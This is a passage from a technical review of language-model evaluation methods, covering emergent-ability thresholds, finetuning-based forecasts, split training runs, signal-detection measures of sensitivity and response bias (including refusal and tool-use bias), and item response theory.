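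Without a reliable grader, a high pass@k may have little practical value. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on mathematics problems rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used majority votes or a scoring model to choose one final answer, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

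## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

If all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump, a metric that gives partial credit should show a gradual rise instead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a jump on MMLU that remained under partial-credit scoring.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokeniser. They saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve benchmarks. This gave them roughly 200 snapshots, far more than the four models behind the arithmetic curves of 2023.

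On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and their scores stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

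The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the chance level for four options. A model that always assigns 100% probability to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, because it scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest. It could halve that score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without knowing any more answers. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

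They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which the 2023 mirage paper found no jump under the Brier score. They suspect that the published chart shows scores divided by the number of options, which would lower the chance level to 0.25 for two options and 0.19 for four. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance.

The threshold is consistent with other researchers' finding that loss on correct answers falls smoothly. Du and colleagues cite a study by Xia and others in which loss on wrong options also fell, and the two losses separated only near the end of training.

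Du and colleagues propose that, as a function of the loss L,

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η (eta) is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. If the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove, the threshold corresponds to a model size of

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The claim is that progress on these tests begins at a definite point. This does not require a discontinuity, because f can start at zero. The measured scores did climb gradually after the threshold.

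### What the scoring and the axis could explain

Probabilities and Brier scores are continuous, but they don't change linearly with a model's logits, the raw numbers it computes for each option and then converts into probabilities. With four options, if the correct option's logit exceeds each of the others by m, its probability is e^m/(e^m + 3).

| Lead of the correct option (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
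|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct option | 25% | 35% | 48% | 60% | 71% |

If the lead grew steadily from zero, the score would rise above chance immediately. The conversion therefore cannot turn steady growth in the lead into a long flat stretch, whereas exact match can do this with steady growth in accuracy per token.

However, the lead might grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. If it quadrupled at each step, from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.56, the share would rise from 25.2% to 25.8%, 28.1%, 38.7% and 81.2%. The first two values would be hard to tell from chance, because a guesser's accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 test questions has a standard error of 0.4 points. Growth by a constant factor is steady on a logarithmic scale, so the objection from measurement theory still applies. The threshold in the data may be the point where progress becomes large enough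 to detect.

The choice of horizontal axis matters less. Plotting scores against loss instead of compute only moves the points sideways, so a flat stretch stays flat, but later progress can look faster. Suppose that 1.7 of the loss is irreducible and each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the rest. The loss then falls from 2.6 to 2.3, 2.1 and 1.97. A score that gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute rises by 17 points per unit decrease in loss at first, then by 25 and then by 38.

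Du and colleagues had good reason to plot scores against loss, because the curves for models of different sizes then coincided, whereas on most benchmarks they differed when plotted against compute. But a loss of 2.2 has no special meaning outside this set of models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokeniser. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and others in which two models had the same perplexity but very different emergent abilities.

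The answer format is a more serious problem. The team applied continuous metrics only to MMLU and C-Eval, and work on the OLMES standard found that a model can identify some correct MMLU answers before it can match them to letters. The threshold might therefore partly mark the point where models learn to use the letters. However, scores on RACE, a reading test the team presented in a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores start improving later because the questions are harder. Scoring the same snapshots on the full text of the options would test the two explanations.

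A jump in the loss itself would be the most direct evidence for an abrupt change, because no metric has converted the loss into a score. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 result of this kind, in which researchers mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Learning changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture, and both changes appeared in the loss on text held back from training. The setting is artificial, but the result shows that a smooth loss on general text does not guarantee a smooth loss on every kind of knowledge.

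### Moving the threshold by finetuning

A model that scores at chance when prompted may still be close to having an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They confirmed that under a probability-based metric, MMLU scores stay flat and then rise, and found the same for CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. They then finetuned snapshots of the models, training them further on examples of the task.

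The finetuned models also stayed near chance and then improved, but the improvement started at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. The more examples the team used, the earlier it started. To describe this, they fitted the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the loss at which scores begin to rise. The turning point E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

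E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning. The team fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter snapshots and checked it against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast turning point was within 0.1 of the true one.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
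|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are acceptable English) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Loss falls slowly with compute, so an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering the loss from 1.8 to 1.7 takes about three times as much compute. The margin of error allowed for a successful forecast was therefore about as wide as how far ahead the forecasts were made, although many of the errors were much smaller. Snell and colleagues also forecast that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the family's largest model has 70 billion.

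The formula assumes a sharp corner at E. A curve that bends gradually would also yield a value for E, so the fit does not establish that the corner is real. The experiment does show, however, that the turning point can move while the metric and the pretrained model stay the same. A few hundred examples can be enough to raise a model's performance above the floor. The flat stretch in a curve for prompted models therefore depends partly on how researchers elicit the ability.

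Snell and colleagues leave open whether finetuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused. Their comparison of two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in training text also counts against a universal loss threshold. With loss measured on the same web text, the second version rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

### Plateaus made of opposite trends

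A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and split the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question as

−(1 − share of the correct option)²

so that 0 is perfect and an even spread over four options scores −0.56. On the hardest questions, scores fell as compute increased and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. Up to about 3 × 10²² operations, the two trends roughly offset each other, and the average stayed flat. After that, both groups improved and the average climbed. Five BIG-bench tasks showed the pattern to varying degrees.

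Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction, which models pick up before they learn to overcome it. One question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average of 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy". They seem to have ignored the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

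At least some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by the scores of the same smaller models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. On every question, a small model gives each option a probability of 25%, a medium model gives A 70% and the other options 10% each, and a larger model gives the correct option 30%. Sorting the questions by the average score of the small and medium models puts those with answer A in the easy group.

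| | Small | Medium | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" questions (answer A) | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| "Hard" questions (answer B, C or D) | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| All questions | −0.56 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

The easy group rises and then falls, while the hard group does the opposite, even though the questions are equally difficult and neither of the first two models can do better than guess.

The examples in the paper fit this explanation. Wu and Lo print twelve MMLU questions with the probabilities from three Pythia models, and in all twelve the 160-million-parameter model has more lopsided probabilities than the 1-billion-parameter model. On an easy question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of chocolate is 37% in the smallest model, 71% in the middle one and 32% in the largest. On a hard question about impact craters, the probability of one wrong option goes from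 48% to 82% and then 36%. The easy group includes adding two long polynomials, and the hard group includes judging whether it is wrong to play noughts and crosses while one's parents sleep. Twelve chosen examples cannot settle whether the explanation is right. Reshuffling the options, or ranking the questions with one set of model families and plotting another, would test it better.

The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, the hard questions no longer showed a clear fall and rise. When they used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share among the options, the fall disappeared on arithmetic and on questions in Persian. But on MMLU, the overall curve stayed flat and then rose sharply even with raw probability, so the probability of the wrong options does not explain that plateau.

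Wu and Lo used this pattern to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it forecast the rise above the threshold, while a standard S-shaped fit did not. But the method has not yet predicted a rise that nobody had already seen. Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye on the full curve, and chose the type of curve to suit the shapes they had seen. For the hard questions they used a quadratic, which must eventually rise if it falls and then levels off. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts.

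### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

All the curves so far in this section show one score for each model size or level of loss. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, however, runs of the same size split into a successful group and a failed one. The two groups appeared under exact match and remained when the team rescored the runs by the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which suggests that the exact-match metric did not cause the split.

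They found a similar split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, this happened at only 10%.

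In the evenly split case, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (a test rejected a single peak at p < 0.001), while the distribution of loss on the training text had only one. The continuous metric also separated some groups of weak runs that accuracy had grouped together. However, a score near 0% is far below what guessing would give, and means that the model failed to produce a valid option. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning the answer format can succeed or fail by chance, but much weaker evidence about knowledge of the 57 subjects. The copies also all came from the same pretrained model.

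Changing the scale cannot merge the two groups. Suppose 45% of runs score below 10%, 45% score above 90% and only 10% fall in between. Any monotone transformation keeps the same runs in each of these three ranges. It could make the chart look even, but only by stretching each group and treating the distance from 10% to 90% as tiny. As the share of successful runs passes one half, the median run moves from the failed group to the successful one on every scale.

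The average depends on how quickly that share changes:

average = s × (average of successful runs) + (1 − s) × (average of failed runs)

where s is the share of successful runs. If successful runs average 90% and failed runs 5%, the overall average is 13.5% when s is 10%, 22% when s is 20% and 73% when s is 80%. A jump from 22% to 73% would then come entirely from more runs succeeding, without any successful run getting better.

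In the addition task, the share mostly grew gradually, so the average did too. The average jumped in an experiment on English grammar, where small transformers had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does"), and a shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first ("doesn't"). The training questions fitted both rules, but Zhao and colleagues varied the proportion of other sentences that favoured the correct one. When this proportion reached 10%, the average score on new sentences jumped from near 0% to about 80%, as most of the 80 runs settled on the correct rule and the rest on the shortcut.

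Larger models did not always have more uniform scores. With 90% favourable sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models mostly scored 100% but sometimes 0%. In a counting task, the average fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The average of the successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

How often a single-run curve jumps depends on the chance of success at each model size. Suppose that chance is 20, 50, 80 and 95% at four sizes. If researchers train one model of each size, there is a 68% chance that the chart will show a single jump from failure to success. The jump will usually come at the second or third size, with equal probability. Someone forecasting the next model would need to know both its chance of success and how good a successful model will be.

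Model size can still limit what a model learns, even when chance affects the result of each run. The split in the addition runs appeared suddenly, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth and at two attention heads when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs failed until the models were larger, so a curve drawn from one run per size could overestimate the minimum.

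Analyses that pool many different models show smoother curves. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models from one snapshot of a public leaderboard and 4,569 from another, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Individual model families could still have thresholds. If these occurred at different model sizes in different families, a curve fitted to thousands of models would show only a gradual rise.

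### Internal reorganisation as the test

Krakauer and colleagues consider the shape of a curve the wrong evidence for or against emergence. In physics, emergence means that a new and much shorter description of a system becomes possible. For example, engineers can predict the flow of a liquid from a few quantities, such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call this jump in performance emergent.

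They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- A new organisation appears as the system grows.
- The system goes through a phase transition, as water does when it freezes.
- The system compresses information internally and uses the compressed form.
- It discovers new building blocks for representing regularities.
- Abilities from one task carry over to others.

They set a high bar for language models because training adjusts every parameter individually, using text that already contains much human knowledge. An ability that looks surprising may be closer to something that training has programmed in. Berti and colleagues turn the idea into three questions: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism predicts the behaviour well enough to make the individual weights irrelevant.

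One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although others described the same network as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on this representation. They find a study of how a language model learned syntax more promising, because test loss fell sharply when a new syntactic structure appeared inside the network. Such evidence can also help settle the dispute over metrics, since it links a change in a score to a separate change in the model.

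The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that steepness is a poor definition of emergence but rejects the demand for a full mechanistic explanation. In his view, a neural network's abilities are emergent because researchers cannot derive them from the behaviour of its individual neurons and can discover them only by training the network. This definition may be too broad, because it would make steady and sudden improvements equally emergent. The test that Krakauer and colleagues propose does distinguish between abilities, but forecasters need to know when an ability will appear, whether or not the network reorganises itself. For example, a company may want to know whether its next model will be able to break into computer systems.

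Measurements of a model's internals also depend on the choice of metric. To show that OthelloGPT represents the board, researchers have to measure how well they can read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. The same progress may look sudden if they count only boards with all 64 squares right, and gradual if they count single squares.

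## Signal-detection measures and response bias

Many tests ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph is real, a statement is true, or a request is harmful. A model may lean towards one answer regardless of the case, which is known as response bias. Because this bias affects accuracy, a rising accuracy curve may mean that newer models judge better or only that they are less biased. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s.

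### Hits, false alarms and evidence

Evaluators choose which cases count as the signal. In a test for AI-generated images, for example, AI images could be the signal and real photographs the noise. The hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases to which the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of noise cases to which it answers yes. With equal numbers of signal and noise cases, accuracy is (H + 1 − FA)/2.

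As in the threshold model of accuracy, the model answers yes when a continuous quantity, here its evidence for a signal, exceeds a threshold. Signal cases and noise cases form two overlapping distributions of evidence, with the signal cases higher on average. If both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

where z(p) is the probit of p. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model says yes readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant to.

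A model with 98% hits and 90% false alarms has a d' of 2.05 − 1.28 = 0.77 and a c of −1.67, and it scores 54% on a balanced test. If its threshold moved to the midpoint (c = 0) while the evidence stayed the same, it would have 65% hits and 35% false alarms. Its score would rise 11 points to 65%, even though it would be no better at telling the cases apart.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a human example. Two people try to pick out faces they have seen before from a mixture of old and new ones. One gets 84% of each kind right. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, and so scores 74% overall. Both have a d' of about 2.0, so their memories are equally good.

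Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting H against FA across all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen signal case carries more evidence than a randomly chosen noise case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the assumptions above, the area is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a probit back into a share. For the model in the example, the area is 0.71 regardless of the threshold.

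Tracing the curve requires graded answers, such as probabilities or ratings. A single yes or no per case gives only one point, and joining it to the corners of the chart with straight lines gives an area of (1 + H − FA)/2. This area equals balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on signal and noise cases. In the example it is 0.54, so response bias still affects it.

Averaging ratings does not remove the bias either. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled people who rate true and fake news from 1 to 7. The evidence distributions for true and fake news were always one standard deviation apart. True news scored on average 1.0 points higher than fake news when the raters used the whole scale, and 2.2 points higher when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. The ROC area varied by only 0.019 across the criterion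 settings compared in the paper.

### A jump produced by bias

A steady change in bias can produce the same curve shape as an emergent ability. For example, five models of increasing size could all have a d' of 2. The smallest might answer yes to nearly every item, with each larger model's criterion one unit closer to neutral than the previous model's.

| Criterion (c) | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
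| Hit rate | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 50.1% | 51.1% | 57.9% | 73.9% | 84.1% |

As a model's response bias falls with scale, its accuracy can stay near chance and then climb even if its sensitivity (d') never changes. No monotone transformation of accuracy can correct this, because the same accuracy can come from many combinations of sensitivity and bias. An unbiased model with a d' of 0.20 scores 54%, and a strongly biased model with a d' of 0.77 can score the same. Evaluators need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to tell the two models apart.

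Bias can also hide a gain in sensitivity. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 198 portraits to 19 models, one at a time. A third were real photographs and the rest were AI-generated versions of the same people. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had judged portraits from the same collection. In the table, AI images are the signal, and the last column gives the accuracy each model would reach with the same d' and a neutral criterion.

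| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | If unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 92.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 64.0% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 58.3% | 71% |

Adults in their 20s had an average d' of 2.33, almost no bias and an accuracy of 88.5%. Claude Fable 5 had a much higher d' but about the same accuracy, because it labeled nearly a quarter of the real photographs as AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower d' than Claude Fable 5 but a higher accuracy.

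The comparison with young adults depends on the prompt, which included four labelled example portraits. When Kim and colleagues replaced the examples with five other sets, Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%.

### When models decide to act

An AI agent has to judge whether a situation calls for action. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model uses a software tool at the right times, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely uses the tool when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it most of the time, often when it should not. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test called FlipAct to measure these two kinds of failure separately.

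Each of FlipAct's 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule defines the evidence for acting as the distance from normal before the action minus the distance after it. A very dry room is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture returns it to normal, so the evidence is +2 and the answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves it five steps away, so the evidence is −3 and the answer is no. In a dangerously wet room, the answers reverse. The model therefore needs the same knowledge about the tools for both rooms, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

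The team fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers,

P(yes) = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

where the slope a is the sensitivity and τ is the amount of evidence at which the model says yes half the time. In the 44 open models they tested, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, it went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters each had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, 18 were too reluctant to act.

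Dong and colleagues then deliberately changed the criterion of four models. They added a fixed vector to each model's internal activations, which made it more likely to say yes, and trained an unaltered copy of the model to imitate the altered one. They tested the retrained copies on six other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points wherever a model had started out too reluctant. Where a model had started out too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell or hardly changed, and in one case it dropped by about ten points. The ROC area changed by no more than 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. This is direct evidence that a change in bias alone can raise a model's score by several points.

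FlipAct's τ is less separate from sensitivity (d') than the formula suggests, because it is almost exactly proportional to c/d'. If d' doubles and c stays the same, τ halves. Within families, τ moved towards zero as models grew, partly because sensitivity rose. The share of yes answers also did not follow a smooth curve. It jumped between evidence scores of −1 and 0, was flat on either side, and never reached one half in 9 of the 21 models. FlipAct therefore relies only on the sign and rank order of τ.

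A criterion can also reflect a preference for one answer word over another. The team checked for this by asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where answering "no" means acting. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no".

### When post-training changes the answers

Post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can change both sensitivity and bias. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether each of 641 German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human", calculated the area under the ROC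 curve from these scores and converted it into d'.

With the same prompt, d' was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% CI −0.56 to −0.11). Qwen3-8B's d' on newspaper segments fell from −0.36 to −1.01. A negative d' means the human texts gave the model more evidence for "AI" than the AI texts did. Bias cannot explain this, because it shifts the evidence for both kinds of text equally.

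Accuracy would not have shown most of these changes. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which keeps balanced accuracy close to 50% whatever the d'. Although the models' answers had low sensitivity, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also separated the texts well. The d' of a model's answers therefore measures how well the model uses information when answering, and it can be low even when the model holds the information needed to tell the texts apart.

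Laubrock also tested whether bias and sensitivity are separate in these models. If they are, telling a model that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, should move the criterion and leave d' unchanged. Across 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14, in no consistent direction. In 24 of them, the criterion could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer with both prompts. The separation is therefore approximate, and a difference in d' of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models may come from the prompt.

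The measured effect of post-training also depended on the wording of the question. Placing the question before the text instead of after it changed the effect in individual comparisons by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall under all three wordings Laubrock tried, so the overall decline is better supported than the result for any one model.

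### When d' depends on the criterion

The formula for d' assumes that evidence has the same variance in signal and noise cases. If the variances differ, a change in the criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in noise cases, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in signal cases. A criterion of 0 gives 77% hits and 50% false alarms, so d' is 0.75. A criterion of 2 gives 40% hits and 2.3% false alarms, so d' rises to 1.75 even though only the model's criterion has changed.

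Evaluators can check the equal-variance assumption by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for many thresholds. Equal variances give a line with a slope of 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) studied calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. Most were far below 1, and the lowest was 0.52.

Cacioli had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli treated correct answers as signal, incorrect answers as noise, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence, so the study measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

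Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the accuracy of the pretrained version of Llama 3 from 59% to 34% but increased its ROC area from 0.75 to 0.86. The ROC area increased without the model learning anything, because the higher temperature changed which answers it gave and spread out their log-probabilities, making the correct answers easier to distinguish from the rest.

Cacioli argues that the usual summary of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, mixes sensitivity with bias. At a temperature of 1.0, this gap was 0.089 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.112 for Mistral, so Llama appeared better calibrated. But a version of d' that allows for unequal variances was 1.39 for Llama and 1.97 for Mistral, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral was better at separating right from wrong answers but more biased. The area under the ROC curve reverses this order, at 0.77 for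 Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Mistral's d' also fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the confidence values differently. The general criticism of calibration scores is still valid, but which of these two models is more sensitive depends on the measure used.

### Near-perfect scores

d' is also unstable when a model makes almost no errors of one kind, because z(100%), like the log-odds of a perfect score, is infinite. In the portrait study, Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI images. Its d' was 5.50 when the software replaced the perfect hit rate with a value just below 100%, and 3.41 after a standard correction that adds half a case to each count.

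The correction caps d' at a value that depends on the number of cases. Each adult in the portrait study judged ten real and ten AI images, so even someone who got all 20 right would have a corrected d' of 3.38, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 3.41. This cap lowers the human average. Kim and colleagues also pooled the answers of all the adults in their 20s, which gave a d' of 2.41 instead of 2.33. The effect is too small to explain the model's lead.

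Laubrock's method has a similar limit. Its highest possible d' is 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748. A curve of d' against model size can therefore level off because the test has too few pairs.

### False interactions

Accuracy and d' rest on different theories of how errors arise. Wixted points out that researchers who use accuracy often do not realise that it, too, depends on assumptions. Accuracy is a proper measure of sensitivity if a model either detects the answer or guesses blindly, which is also the assumption behind the correction for guessing. The share of cases the model detects is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA).

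The two theories predict different accuracies for the model with 98% hits and 90% false alarms if its preference for yes were removed. Its accuracy would stay at 54% if it detects 8% of cases and guesses on the rest, but would rise to 65% if it weighs graded evidence. Evaluators can test which theory fits better by changing the model's bias, for example with different prompts, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The points should fall on a straight line under the guessing theory and on a curve under signal detection theory.

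The choice between accuracy and d' matters even when no model is biased, because a removable interaction can appear in one measure and not the other. If one unbiased model family improves from 60% to 70% accuracy and another from 80% to 90%, both gain 10 percentage points, but d' rises by 0.54 for the first and 0.88 for the second.

Psychologists have simulated how often using the wrong measure leads to false conclusions. They simulated two groups doing a yes/no task under two conditions. One group was better and one condition was easier, but nobody had a response bias, and the conditions affected both groups equally on the scale that generated the data. A test for an interaction between group and condition should then give a false positive 5% of the time. When the data followed signal detection theory, analysing H − FA gave false positives about 70% of the time, with large effects and 24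 people per group. When the data followed the guessing theory, analysing d' gave false positives more than 80% of the time in the worst case, with 48 people per group.

Larger samples made the problem worse because they estimated the wrong pattern more precisely. A mismatched measure could also hide real interactions. Even d' produced false interactions on data that followed signal detection theory. This happened when the better group had about 98% hits and 2% false alarms in the easier condition, because a ceiling effect held down that group's scores.

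### Tests that suit these measures

Signal-detection measures work best when every case belongs to one of two known classes, the test includes many cases from each, and the model gives the same kind of answer to every case. These conditions hold for detecting AI-generated images, judging whether statements are true, and deciding whether to use a tool.

Signal-detection measures can also be applied to refusals if the test includes both harmful and harmless requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. It found that system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, mainly changed the models' general readiness to refuse. If a new prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 98%, but also raises refusals of harmless ones from 16% to 50%,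 the model is no better at telling them apart. On a test with only harmful requests, this would look like progress, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A simpler safeguard is to report the accuracy on each class separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models strongly favour yes and others no, and takes the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline. For the model with 98% hits and 90% false alarms, the lower accuracy is 10%, which reveals the bias. But this measure still depends on both bias and sensitivity, since the same model would score 65% with a neutral criterion.

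Sensitivity also cannot replace accuracy for someone deciding whether to use a model. If 90% of cases are signals, the biased model will be right 89% of the time and the neutral one 65%. The best criterion depends on how common signals are and how harmful each kind of error is, so a user needs both H and FA.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by showing a signal case and a noise case together and asking which is the signal. The model then compares the two instead of applying a yes/no threshold. Wixted considers percent correct a good measure for deciding which of two conditions gives better performance on such tests. The order of the options can still matter. In Laubrock's study, which showed one text at a time, the pretrained OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages AI-written when the prompt listed the two possible answers in one order, and none of them when it listed the answers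 in the other order. Averaging over both orders reduces this effect.

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a program or working out a sum, usually have no noise cases, where the correct response is to produce nothing, so they have no false-alarm rate. Cacioli's study avoids this problem by treating the model's own right and wrong answers as the two classes. But the classes then differ from model to model, and a weak model that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones well can have a higher d' than a strong model that does so poorly. The result also depends on the grader. A manual check found that Cacioli's automatic scoring had marked 30% of the correct answers wrong, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete or the model had been wordy.

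## Modelling a latent ability instead of plotting scores

Like signal detection theory, item response theory (IRT) explains answers by something that nobody can observe. Psychologists developed it for exams, but it applies to right and wrong answers of any kind. It assumes that each model has a latent ability and each item a difficulty, which together determine how likely the model is to answer correctly. Researchers estimate the abilities from the answers and then plot ability, instead of the score, against compute. This can remove the part of a curve's shape that comes from the choice of items, but it requires assumptions about how ability produces answers.

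### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

A common version of the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × σ(d × (θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, d, sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones, and g is the chance of guessing the answer. The logistic function σ is the link function, which turns ability into a probability of success. Many analyses leave out g, and the Rasch model also gives every item the same d.

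Suppose a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty. If d is 1 and guessing is impossible, the model succeeds 73% of the time. If d is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. If d is 1 and the model can guess from four options, it succeeds 80% of the time.

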